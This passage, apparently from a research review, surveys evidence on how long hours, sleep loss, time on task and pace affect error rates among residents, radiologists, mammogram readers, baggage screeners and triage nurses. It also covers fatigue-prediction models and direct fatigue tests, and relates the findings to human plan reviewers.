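Surveys cover far more residents than the trials and link long hours to errors much more consistently. Barger and colleagues asked interns across the United States to report monthly on their hours, their mistakes and whether they had nodded off at work. In months with one to four shifts of 24 hours or more, the odds that an intern reported at least one significant error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high as in months without such shifts (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 3.7). In months with five or more, the odds were 7.5 times as high (7.2 to 7.8).

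The study can establish less about errors than these figures suggest. The interns decided for themselves whether fatigue had caused a mistake, and an intern who had been up all night would naturally blame tiredness for an error that they might otherwise have put down to inexperience. The confidence intervals are narrow because the survey was large, and they do not account for this bias.

A later study, *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents*, followed more than 4,800 senior residents over eight years. Self-reported errors became more common once residents worked over 48 hours a week, and the risk doubled above 60 hours, well below the American limit of 80. Part of the increase could be because residents who work longer hours treat more patients and so have more chances to make mistakes.

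Weaver, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) found that interns who worked under the 16-hour limit reported significant errors at a 32% lower rate than interns who worked before it. The comparison spans more than a decade in which hospitals also changed in other ways. Lark and colleagues cite another study that found more self-reported errors after the 2011 reform, so even survey results conflict on the effect of that rule.

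*Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours* tries to separate several causes of errors in a survey of 661 residents. Those who slept less than six hours on working days had 1.66 times the odds of reporting an error (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.51), and those with more than six on-call shifts a month had 1.87 times the odds (1.16 to 3.02). The length of the longest shift also had a small association with errors. However, residents answered all the questions at one time, and the most demanding hospitals may combine short sleep, frequent call and too many patients.

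Long hours also endanger residents. Lark and colleagues describe research in which residents who worked more than 80 hours a week and also had very long shifts reported more car crashes. Needle injuries and moments of inattention also rose with hours. A long shift can lead to a crash on the way home even if no patient was harmed, and better staffing on the ward would not make the drive safer.

### Hours and workload

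Lark and colleagues reviewed 24 studies for the ACGME to inform the current revision. They found no significant differences in deaths, readmissions or length of stay when hour rules changed. They also found none in deaths following a complication, which should be more sensitive to how quickly a resident notices a problem. They found reasonable agreement that working more than 80 hours a week is associated with bad outcomes, but continuing disagreement about shifts longer than 24 hours. About half the studies came from FIRST, iCOMPARE or ROSTERS, and Karl Bilimoria, who led FIRST, was one of the reviewers.

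The review doesn't show that long shifts are safe. Most of the patient studies measured deaths and other outcomes that residents' errors affect only a little. The reviewers note that few studies have examined outcomes closely tied to fatigue, such as mistakes in ordering drugs, and that other staff catch many of these mistakes. They also found no trial or study across several institutions of what happened after the 2017 change.

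Together, the Harvard trial and the laboratory evidence are good evidence that ending 24-hour shifts reduces errors if residents sleep more and the hospital replaces the lost hours. The trial does not identify 16 hours as a threshold, and it provides little evidence about small schedule changes that don't affect how much residents sleep. ROSTERS is equally good evidence against shortening shifts without checking the workload. It is weaker evidence that the additional patients caused the additional errors, because the researchers did not assign workload separately from hours.

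The lesson for people who review decisions is that a limit on hours can leave them less tired but more rushed. If an organisation cuts its reviewers' shifts by a quarter, it needs a third more reviewers to keep each reviewer's hourly number of decisions the same. If it hires nobody, each reviewer must judge a third more decisions an hour, and any benefit from better sleep has to outweigh the harm from having less time for each decision.

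The ACGME's rules set numerical limits on residents' hours, but its common requirements set no maximum number of patients. Committees for individual specialties may specify a suitable workload. If they don't, each programme's director must monitor residents' workloads and spread the work across the team.

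## Do people who check images or slides miss more as the hours pass?

Reading medical images, airport X-rays or cervical smears resembles plan review more than a medical resident's work does. Readers check one item after another, nearly all harmless, and decide whether to pass or stop each one. In laboratory experiments, people doing this kind of work often start missing more within half an hour, but in the largest field studies they mostly don't, unless the items arrive quickly. There is less evidence on whether lost sleep or night work makes these readers miss more.

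### Mackworth's clock

In Mackworth's 1948 experiments, people watched a clock hand that normally moved one position at a time and tried to spot its rare double jumps. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth recommended that nobody keep this kind of watch for more than 30 minutes.

Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, as did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to pay close attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

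Psychologists still disagree about what gets worse. Observers may become less able to tell whether a signal is present, or they may keep that ability but want stronger evidence before they report anything. Either change makes them miss more, but only the stricter standard also reduces false alarms. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter standard, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of ability. Klein and Feltmate describe a further possibility, that people look away or daydream for part of the session. This lowers both detections and false alarms, and is hard to distinguish from the other two.

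In an experiment from the 1960s, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and people had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. Over time they reported fewer real targets and raised fewer false alarms, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change. They had become more reluctant to report a target, and more so when targets were rare. If the same happens in plan review, a reviewer who rarely sees a bad plan could drift towards approving everything without becoming worse at judging plans. The only visible sign would be fewer objections, which a manager might take to mean that the plans had improved.

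### Radiologists at the end of the day

Krupinski and colleagues tested 20 radiologists and 20 residents on 60 sets of bone X-rays before and after a day of clinical work. According to *Fatigue in radiology*, a review of the field, their score fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The score is the probability that a reader finds a random image with a fracture more suspicious than a random image without one. Readers therefore ranked such pairs wrongly 11.5% of the time before work and 14.8% after it, an increase of more than a quarter.

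The researchers also recorded eye movements on some of the images. Late in the day, readers spent longer on each image and took longer to look directly at a fracture, whether or not they went on to report it, according to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*. Since they were slower as well as less accurate, they were not just rushing. A second experiment, in which 44 readers looked for lung nodules on CT scans, gave similar results. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the decline in finding fractures was larger among residents than among experienced radiologists, and studies of chest X-rays from the 1970s and 1980s have produced conflicting results on whether there is an end-of-day decline.

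These experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about real work. Half of the bone cases contained a fracture, a far higher rate of problems than in most screening, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A day of clinical work also combines many hours awake, many hours at a screen and a large number of images, so the experiments cannot show which of the three reduced accuracy.

Studies of real shifts have the same difficulty. Ruutiainen and colleagues compared residents' overnight reports with the final reports by senior radiologists. According to *Errors in Radiology*, their main result was that 29% of all errors fell in the last two hours of 12-hour night shifts, which makes errors about twice as frequent per hour as in the first ten. But those last two hours come during or soon after the circadian low, when the resident has also been awake and reading for longest. If more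 scans arrived towards morning, residents would have made more errors per hour even with an unchanged miss rate.

Other data on night reading are less clear. In a correction to their 2023 study of fracture X-rays, Huhtanen and colleagues report no significant overall increase in errors on evening or night shifts, although residents made more errors at night than on morning or evening shifts. They also found that 18% of missed diagnoses occurred between 3 and 5 p.m., which they attribute to fatigue. It is hard to tell whether 18% is high without knowing what share of the images people read in those two hours.

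Breaks make radiologists feel less tired, but it is less certain that they improve accuracy. In *Take a break*, radiologists read three-dimensional breast scans for two hours. Those who had a break reported less fatigue, and measurements of their blinking also indicated less fatigue, but their accuracy was not significantly different from that of radiologists who had no break. The researchers point out that the readers were experienced and that the session may have included too few cases to show an effect.

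### A million mammograms

Researchers looked for the vigilance decrement on a very large scale in English breast screening, using real patients' mammograms. Two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms separately, in batches. If both start at the top of the list, both will have been reading longest when they reach the women at the bottom. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to work in the same order or in opposite orders. With opposite orders, a woman whom one reader saw late in the batch would be among the first the other saw.

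The trial included 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, and reversing the order made no detectable difference. The programme found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and in 0.87% with the same order (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points). The trial was designed to detect a gain of one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, and the result rules out a gain that large.

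The researchers found that readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). But readers recalled fewer women for further tests, on average 6.4% at the start of a batch and 4.6% by the 40th case, and most of the recalls they stopped making would have been false alarms.

Reading 40 cases takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short to show whether readers miss more over time. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore used the same trial to follow readers through the cases of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also counted cancers diagnosed within three years of a clear result, which include those the readers had missed.

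| | At the start | 200th woman |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for tests | 4.66% | 3.24% |
| Average time per woman | 73.7 seconds | 55.1 seconds |
| Cancers detected | | no significant change |

The researchers concluded that accuracy improved over a session, because readers raised fewer false alarms and caught about as many cancers. They recommended letting readers work without interruption for as long as they choose.

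The change in cancer detection was not statistically significant, but a real decline remains possible. The odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five additional women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded, that is a fall in the odds of about 4% over 100 women and 8% over 200, with the interval at 200 running from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. These percentages are rough because the published factor is rounded.

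They also fit the one comparable study, from Norway, better than the two conclusions would suggest. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the Norwegian study covered 610,104 women and found a statistically significant 5% fall in detected cancers over the first 100 cases, or 0.2 fewer per 1,000 women. False recalls fell by 10 per 1,000, so readers spared about 50 healthy women a recall for each cancer they no longer caught. The study was purely observational, and readers might have put difficult cases aside for later.

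In both countries, readers seem to have required stronger evidence of cancer as they went on, much like the people who watched the disks. Breaks partly reversed this. English readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after any break of at least 20 minutes. Whether that justifies more breaks depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. In breast screening, extra suspicion mostly produces unnecessary tests. In plan review, extra suspicion could be worthwhile, because one bad plan could do great harm and a false alarm may take only a few minutes to resolve.

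The working conditions probably helped the English readers. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, whereas Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment. Readers set their own pace and could stop when they were tired, so the data may include little work by exhausted people. The trial did not record sleep or how long readers had worked that day.

### Twenty minutes at the airport X-ray

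Under a 2015 EU regulation, people who screen cabin baggage at airports "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stay away from images for at least ten minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, quotes the rule in its newsletter. At a checkpoint, screeners can spend the ten minutes on another task, such as searching bags, but airports increasingly have staff view the images in a separate room, where changing tasks is harder.

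The rule is expensive if screeners have no other work to do during the ten minutes away from the screen. They spend two thirds of their time on images, so three people are needed to staff two X-ray screens. If they could work for 40 minutes before a ten-minute break, five people could staff four screens.

An airport security expert consulted for *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) said the limit probably came from vigilance experiments like Mackworth's. It did not come from research on X-ray images. The paper also describes the best evidence for the limit, a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez. That study used software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, so that an airport can count misses. When screeners viewed no more than 5.4 images a minute, the share of these weapons they missed stayed stable for the full 30 minutes.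 Above that pace, it rose from 6% to 8% after 20 minutes and to 13% after 30, so most of the increase came after the point where the European rule requires a change of task.

Other experiments found no such decline. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), professional screeners checked simulated baggage for an hour, either with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes or with no breaks. Performance did not fall in either group, although the people without breaks felt more distressed. Chavaillaz and colleagues compared three break schedules among novices in 2019 and found no difference in performance. In an older laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, professional screeners worked for four hours. After the first hour they detected fewer threats but also worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they had become stricter about what they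 counted as a threat.

The 2023 study took place at a working airport. For four months, 22 screeners viewed images for up to an hour at a time, while a control group of 19 kept to roughly 20 minutes. All of them worked in a separate room. On average, the hour-long group detected 85.5% of the inserted weapons and the control group 85.7%. Time on task made no significant difference at a low or average pace. At a high pace, screeners detected fewer weapons as the session went on, which supports Meuter and Lacherez. The screeners also sped up and sent fewer bags for a manual search.

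Buser and colleagues argue that people under pressure save effort by deciding faster, and so pass more items. If screeners had simply run out of mental energy, they would be expected to slow down. The decline also wasn't worst when few bags came through, which is when boredom should have had the most effect.

The paper suggests that airports could allow sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get the same results. The evidence is reasonable but has limits. Screeners in the long-session group could stop early if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so few of the data come from people who had to keep going for the full hour. On average, these screeners said that continuing became difficult after 39 minutes and that 32 minutes would be ideal. Screeners might do worse in a fixed 40-minute shift at a noisy checkpoint. The pace was high for only about 15% of the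 images, so the average over all sessions is weak evidence about a holiday rush, when protection from fatigue matters most.

Differences between people accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, pace, time of day and session date combined. An airport that wants to catch more weapons might therefore gain more from choosing and training its screeners well than from changing the length of their sessions.

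### Screening at night

None of these studies tested how lack of sleep affects screeners. Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues come closer in *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance* (2024). They analysed about four million decisions by 1,437 screeners at a European airport and compared shifts that started between midnight and 3 a.m. (night), 3 and 6 a.m. (early morning), and 6 and 8 a.m. Screeners detected about 95% of inserted threats, with no significant difference between the shifts. False alarms were 2% more frequent on night shifts than on the latest shifts, and 3% more frequent on early morning shifts. Decision speed rose and fell roughly as expected from the body clock.

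Basner and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier laboratory experiment. Volunteers missed no more threats on a simulated night shift than on a day shift, but they raised 16% more false alarms. In contrast, false alarms tend to fall as people spend longer on a task, and people who had been awake for about 23 hours had many more misses and false alarms on the Mackworth clock test.

The airport data do not establish that tired people screen as well as rested ones, because Riz à Porta and colleagues did not know how long anyone had slept. Even the comparison group had to get up early, and many people on nights worked two or three similar shifts in a row, which may have helped them adapt. Screeners also rotated between tasks, so nearly all sessions lasted about 20 minutes. This rotation may have hidden an effect that would appear in a reviewer who worked at one screen all night.

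### A ceiling on slides

Federal regulations in the United States allow one person to examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, and require at least eight hours for that number. Someone who screens for four hours may examine up to 50. Congress ordered a limit in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff had missed cancers.

The ceiling is lower for shorter shifts, so it limits the average pace as well as the total. Each slide gets at least 4.8 minutes on average, although the formula allows a screener to hurry through one hour and slow down in the next. The regulations describe 100 slides as an absolute maximum, not a target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on the accuracy of that person's past work, and review it at least every six months.

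Specialists have argued that 100 slides a day is too many. In 2013 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using automated imaging average no more than 70 slides a day per screener, with at most seven hours of screening. This expert advice does not establish how much the miss rate changes between 70 and 100 slides.

A number like this does not transfer to other work. At the typical English speed of 36 seconds per woman, a mammogram reader would reach 100 cases in an hour. Rules on breaks also vary widely. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that English guidance on cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, but they would let mammogram readers continue for hours.

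### Does deciding itself wear people out?

A cap on the number of decisions makes most sense if each decision uses up some mental capacity, so that the hundredth is worse than the tenth even for a rested person who takes breaks. This idea is called decision fatigue. Its best-known evidence is a study in which judges granted parole much more often in the morning or just after a meal. Other researchers have reported that doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in the day. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day session, but only 20% of those they saw last.

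Patterns in decisions over the day can arise without fatigue. Clinics and courts don't schedule cases at random, and different people turn up at different times of day. Researchers who look for a pattern after seeing the data can also interpret almost any change as a sign of fatigue, since a tired doctor might prescribe either more or less.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tried to avoid both problems. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line who rate how urgently each caller needs care. The telephone system assigns calls to nurses more or less at random. Before obtaining the data, the researchers committed to the predictions that tired nurses would fall back more often on their own usual rating for that type of call and would give higher ratings to be safe.

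The study's best comparison is between nurses finishing the morning shift and nurses starting the next one, who both take calls from the same pool of patients in the afternoon.

| | Finishing a shift | Starting a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average time at work | 6.5 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Average calls already taken | 25.6 | 4.2 |

The two groups made nearly the same decisions. Nurses at the end of a shift had 1.07 times the odds of choosing their usual rating (95% credible interval 0.94 to 1.20), and their urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher. The comparison of calls just before and just after a break also supported neither prediction. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if there was no effect as under the researchers' model of decision fatigue.

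In the same data, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at about 8 a.m., 19.3% at about 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. This pattern could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. Andersson and colleagues attribute it mainly to the callers, since different problems arise at different hours and clinics close in the evening. This is a good reason to distrust studies that use time of day as a measure of tiredness.

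Some evidence still supports decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare. One of the largest analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts and found that forecasts became less accurate as an analyst issued more of them in a day. Unlike most of the medical studies, it measured whether people were right. But analysts can choose what to work on first and may leave the companies they know least until last, which could also explain the drop in accuracy. Another of the 23 articles is based on interviews with 14 nurses, which can show that people feel worn out by decisions but not that they decide worse.

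The Swedish study is better designed than most of this literature, and it makes a large, general effect unlikely. It is weaker evidence about missed errors. Of the 231,076 calls collected, the afternoon comparison used at most 9,648 and the comparison around breaks at most 3,794. Andersson and colleagues also could not check whether a rating was correct. If tired nurses overrated some callers and underrated others, the average could stay the same while the nurses missed more emergencies. The nurses typically handled only about 21 calls per shift, had decision-support software and took regular breaks. A person who approves several hundred actions a day could still get worse in a way that these nurses did not.

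### Sleep, time on task or volume?

| Work | Comparison | Did people miss more? |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | after half an hour | yes |
| Bone X-rays, experiment | after a day's work | yes, accuracy fell |
| Scans read overnight | last 2 of 12 hours | probably |
| Mammograms, England | up to 200 women | no significant change |
| Mammograms, Norway | first 100 women | yes, slightly |
| Baggage, low or average pace | up to an hour | no significant change |
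| Baggage, high pace | 30 minutes to an hour | yes |
| Baggage at night | night and morning shifts | no significant change |

Time on task best explains the declines within a single session, but its effect depends heavily on the pace. People who can work at their own pace and stop when they wish seem to get only slightly worse over an hour or two, while those who must keep up with a fast stream of items begin to miss more within half an hour. Most of the declines in real work look like a growing readiness to pass items, so a supervisor who tracked only missed errors, or only false alarms, would misread them.

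The effect of volume is harder to isolate because the number of items rises with time at the screen. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted mammograms as a stand-in for time, so their study cannot separate the two. In the 2023 baggage trial, the long-session group viewed roughly seven images a minute, or about 420 in a full hour, with no significant decline. Meuter and Lacherez found a decline among baggage screeners after 30 minutes at anything above 5.4 images a minute, which could be as few as 160 or so images. If the running total mattered most, the screeners in the 2023 trial should have done worse. However, the two airports differed in other ways, and the comparison also suggests that a pace that is safe at one may be too fast at the other.

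Sleep is the least tested of the three in this kind of work. Lost sleep could explain why radiologists make more errors at the end of night shifts, but so could the body clock or a long spell of reading. The airport study had no information on sleep. Laboratory results on attention are still the better guide to how a short night affects someone who checks items for a living, and they give more reason for concern than the airport data do.

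## Can fatigue be predicted or tested instead of counted in hours?

Hour limits are the same for two people on the same shift, even if one slept eight hours beforehand and the other five. An employer can also try to predict tiredness from people's schedules or test for it directly. Predictions are useful for comparing rosters, but neither method has proved reliable at identifying who is too tired to work.

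### The two-process model

Most fatigue predictions start from the two-process model of sleep, which Alexander Borbély of the University of Zurich published in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, which builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the daily rhythm of the body clock. Skeldon and Dijk write in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (2025) that all current models for managing fatigue risk are based to some extent on these two processes.

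Sleep pressure, S, runs from 0 to 1. After t hours awake it is:

S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) × exp(−t/18.2)

After t hours asleep it is:

S(t) = S₀ × exp(−t/4.2)

S₀ is the pressure at the start of the period awake or asleep. Pressure changes fastest at first, then levels off. It falls much faster during sleep than it rises while awake, so eight hours of sleep can make up for 16 hours awake. The shape of the second curve comes from the slow brain waves of deep sleep. Borbély (2022) recalls in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* that experiments showed these waves decline exponentially over the night. The constants 18.2 and 4.2 come from a study of only eight healthy people, according to *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment*.

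If a person wakes with a sleep pressure of 0.20, it rises to 0.67 after 16 hours awake and to 0.79 after 24. If the person goes to bed at 16 hours, eight hours of sleep lower it to 0.10, while five hours lower it only to 0.20.

In the full model, people fall asleep when the pressure reaches an upper threshold and wake when it drops to a lower one, and the body clock raises and lowers both thresholds over the day. *Optimization of light exposure* uses a simpler formula for sleepiness, S − 0.1333 × C, where S is the pressure and C is the state of the body clock. The table applies this formula to someone who wakes at 7 a.m. with a pressure of 0.20 and stays up all night. The table assumes C follows a smooth wave from −1 at 4 a.m. to 1 at 4 p.m.

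| Time | Hours awake | Sleep pressure | Sleepiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | 9 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 11 p.m. | 16 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 4 a.m. | 21 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 7 a.m. | 24 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 1 p.m. | 30 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

A person who has been up all night becomes less sleepy during the second morning, although the pressure to sleep is still rising. They can therefore feel better by lunchtime without having recovered.

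The model handles sleep debt badly. The person who slept for five hours starts the next day at twice the pressure of the one who slept for eight, but after another 16 hours awake they are nearly the same, at 0.67 and 0.63. If someone sleeps five hours every night, the model's pressure on waking levels off at about 0.22 within a few days, but in the Pennsylvania experiment, people on short sleep had more and more lapses for two weeks. Skeldon and Dijk note that a related model uses much longer time constants, of about 45 hours, which may be better for simulating how lost sleep affects performance.

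### Planning software

The best-documented planning model is SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness), which researchers developed for the US Army and Air Force. It combines sleep pressure, the body clock and the grogginess that follows waking into an effectiveness score from 0 to 100, which estimates alertness and reaction speed. *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules* (Hursh, Raslear and colleagues, 2006) equates a score of 70 with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, or with 21 hours awake after a good night's sleep.

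In SAFTE, unlike in the basic two-process model, sleep debt can keep growing. Someone who sleeps eight hours every night has a predicted score of 97 at 4 p.m. After one night of five hours the score is 92, and after seven such nights it is 82. Even the well-rested person has a predicted score of only 70 at 4 a.m. after 21 hours awake.

The main European alternative is the three-process model, which its developers based on people's own ratings of their sleepiness. The third process is grogginess after waking. The Boeing Alertness Monitor, which airlines use to check rosters, is now based on this model, according to *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*. In *Validating and Extending the Three Process Model of Alertness in Airline Operations*, Ingre, Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2014) collected sleep and sleepiness reports from 136 aircrew through a phone app and added jet lag to the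 model.

A scheduler usually knows when people will work but not when they will sleep, so fatigue-prediction software must estimate their sleep. The railway version of SAFTE subtracts commuting time from the gaps between shifts and estimates how much an average worker would sleep in the time left. It then calculates a score for every minute awake, and the scheduler can look for shifts in which the score drops too low.

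The guess about sleep is often wrong. *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* compares SAFTE predictions with questionnaires from Brazilian aircrew. In 47 of 263 cases, the person filled in the questionnaire at a time when the software had predicted they would be asleep. In the other 216, the scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings of their own fatigue (−0.24, or about 6% of the variation) and sleepiness (−0.18). They also underestimated how tired people felt in the evening. Part of the mismatch may come from the ratings, since people judge their own tiredness poorly. *Sleep, time, and space* reports that another model, SAFE, did better when compared with reaction times, with a correlation of 0.57, but also underestimated evening fatigue.

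*Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables* points out that these models also leave out the type of task. A reviewer who checks ten plans an hour would get the same score as one who checks a hundred on the same schedule.

### A test against railway accidents

Hursh and colleagues tested SAFTE on about 1,400 accidents at five American freight railroads. Crew errors had caused about 400, and track or equipment faults had caused the rest. The researchers used the crews' work schedules for the previous 30 days to estimate each crew member's score at the time of the accident and throughout the month. If fatigue played no part, the share of accidents at each score should match the share of working time spent at that score.

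The table shows the results for accidents that crew errors caused. Each crew member counts as one case, and most trains had two.

| Predicted score | Share of working time | Share of cases | Risk compared with an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 42% | 35% | 16% lower |
| 90 or below | 58% | 65% | 11% higher |
| 70 or below | 19% | 23% | 21% higher |
| 50 or below | 2.7% | 4.5% | 65% higher |

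Risk rose steadily as the score fell. Accidents from faulty track or equipment showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that fatigue explains the link. Some of the errors that were unusually common at low scores were also ones a tired crew might make, such as running a stop signal, but there were too few of each type to test this statistically.

Even so, more than a third of the accidents happened at scores above 90, where the model predicts that people are fully alert. A railroad that banned all work at scores of 70 or below would have lost 19% of its working time and still had 77% of the accidents. If all work had been as safe as work at scores above 90, there would have been 16% fewer accidents, a worthwhile reduction, assuming that fatigue caused the whole difference.

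The 65% figure is based on only 33 crew members, some of them probably from the same train. Hursh and colleagues also reported a correlation of −0.93 between score and risk, but they calculated it across six bands of scores, and averaging within bands removes most of the differences between individuals. They warned that a model based only on schedules cannot determine how tired a particular person is. Hursh had also led the published work describing SAFTE, so the study was not an independent test.

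The Federal Railroad Administration's *Procedures for Validation and Calibration of Human Fatigue Models* reports that a second tool, FAID, also passed a test against railway accidents, but the researchers had to compare it with an already calibrated model to work out what risk its scores represented. *Modelling the effectiveness of fatigue countermeasures in rail operations* (Sherry and Philbrick, 2017) reports that comparisons of several models found little difference between them, and that none predicted the effects of restricted sleep very well. This is a serious weakness because short sleep is typical among railway workers.

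### How an airline can leave the standard limits

U.S. airlines may exceed the standard limits for pilots if the FAA approves a fatigue risk management system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fatigue risk management system* requires the system to provide "at least an equivalent level of safety" against fatigue-related accidents and incidents. The system must include a policy, training, a way for staff to report fatigue, monitoring of crews, incident reporting and an evaluation of how well it works.

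The airline has to make its case in writing. *Preparing Safety Cases for Operating Outside Prescriptive Fatigue Risk Management Regulations* (Gander, Mangie and colleagues, 2017) describes the four parts of such a case: which rules and flights it covers, how tired the pilots are likely to be, what the airline will do about it, and how it will keep checking. If the FAA asks for new data, it must approve the study design before it lets the airline fly outside the rule to collect them.

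Their example is flights with three pilots, who take turns resting. On shorter flights, the standard rest rule required the landing pilot to take the last of the three breaks. Many pilots preferred the second because it fell between meal services, when the cabin was quieter. Delta Air Lines, which funded the work and employed two of the researchers, wanted to let pilots choose.

The researchers listed 4,151 flights scheduled for one month and estimated how long the landing pilot would have been awake at the start of the descent. On the longest flight, a pilot who slept in the second break would have been awake for about four hours, compared with about 50 minutes for one who slept in the third. The researchers also compared when each break fell in the pilots' body-clock cycle, and argued that the third break was not always better for sleep.

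The FAA asked for evidence from real flights. In 280 surveys, pilots reported about as much sleep in the second break as in the third, and felt no more tired at the start of the descent. The FAA then asked for an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough not to matter. The researchers set the largest acceptable difference at 13 minutes of sleep, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from 7 minutes less to 8 minutes more. The FAA approved the change in 2014.

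This is more evidence than most employers collect about a break rule, but it has weaknesses. The pilots reported their own sleep and tiredness. The researchers chose the 13-minute margin after seeing the first results, and they acknowledged that no experiment supported it. The study compared sleep rather than safety because accidents are too rare to compare directly.

Ultra-long flights, which last more than 16 hours, are a bolder use of the same approach. Singapore Airlines introduced the first, between Singapore and Los Angeles, according to the Sleep/Wake Research Centre. The regulator, the airline, the pilots' association and outside scientists had taken part in the assessment, which began in 1998, the Flight Safety Foundation (2005) reported. The main safeguard is sleep on board. *In flight sleep pilot fatigue and psychomotor vigilance task performance* describes a study of 70 pilots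 on ultra-long and ordinary long flights, who wore sleep trackers, rated their fatigue and took five-minute reaction tests before, during and after each flight. Every pilot slept on every flight. On the route from Auckland to Chicago, researchers collected data when flights began and again when the airline changed the crew's make-up, according to *Managing the challenge of fatigue for pilots operating ultra-long range flights* (2024).

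According to FAA's *N 8900.346* (2016), a division of the FAA reviews each US airline's system and any later revision. The airline does most of the day-to-day checking itself. At Delta, for example, a programme director and a safety group evaluate the fatigue reports that pilots file.

### Testing people directly

A short reaction test measures attention at the moment a person takes it. In *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023) analysed 95,493 three-minute tests that air ambulance staff took at the start and end of duty periods and after night transports. A response slower than 355 milliseconds or a tap before the signal counted as an error, and 12 errors meant a fail. Most of the researchers worked for the company that supplies the test.

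| Sleep in the previous 24 hours | Tests at the start of duty | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 951 | 4.5% |
| 4 to 7 hours | 26,323 | 2.4% |
| 7 to 9 hours | 27,340 | 1.5% |
| Over 9 hours | 2,333 | 2.3% |

People who had slept less than four hours failed the test three times as often as those who had slept seven to nine, but more than 95% of them still passed. Of the failures at the start of duty, 41% came from people who reported at least seven hours of sleep. These results may still be correct, because some people cope well with a short night and others are inattentive for reasons other than lack of sleep. But an employer could not use a pass as proof that someone had slept enough, and the study did not check whether people who failed later made more errors at work.

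The researchers excluded tests with an average reaction time above one second as poor data, which may have removed some of the sleepiest people. Staff failed 3.7% of tests taken partway through a duty period and 2.0% of those taken at the start, so testing only before a shift would miss some of the tiredness that develops later.

Failing the test had no automatic consequence during the study. Staff saw their results and decided for themselves whether to stop working. If failing means losing a shift, tired staff who want to work may try to pass by concentrating hard for three minutes, and rested staff could fail on purpose to go home.

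Eye and face sensors can monitor people while they work, typically by measuring blinking, how long the eyelids stay closed, or whether the head drops. These measurements can reveal that someone is nodding off, but they can miss a reviewer who stares at a plan with open eyes and takes nothing in. Breaks made radiologists' blinking look less tired but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

Even a good sensor raises many false alarms when drowsiness is uncommon. Suppose it detects 90% of drowsy hours and wrongly flags 5% of alert ones, and a reviewer is drowsy for 20 hours in every 1,000. It would then flag 18 drowsy hours and 49 alert ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false, and people may start ignoring them. A camera that runs all day also records much more than tiredness, and staff who fear that managers will use the recordings against them have a reason to avoid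 or obstruct the camera.

Planted test items, such as fake weapons in airport X-ray images, measure the miss rate directly. They reveal misses from any cause, including poor training, and don't depend on a theory about sleep.

However, a single shift contains too few planted items to judge one person. For example, a reviewer might miss 10% of planted errors when rested and 20% when tired, and see ten in a shift. If the employer treats two or more misses as a warning, it will detect 62% of the tired shifts but also flag 26% of the rested ones. Combined results from many shifts are much more reliable, so planted items are better suited to comparing night shifts with day shifts, or the first hour with the fourth, than to deciding who should go home.

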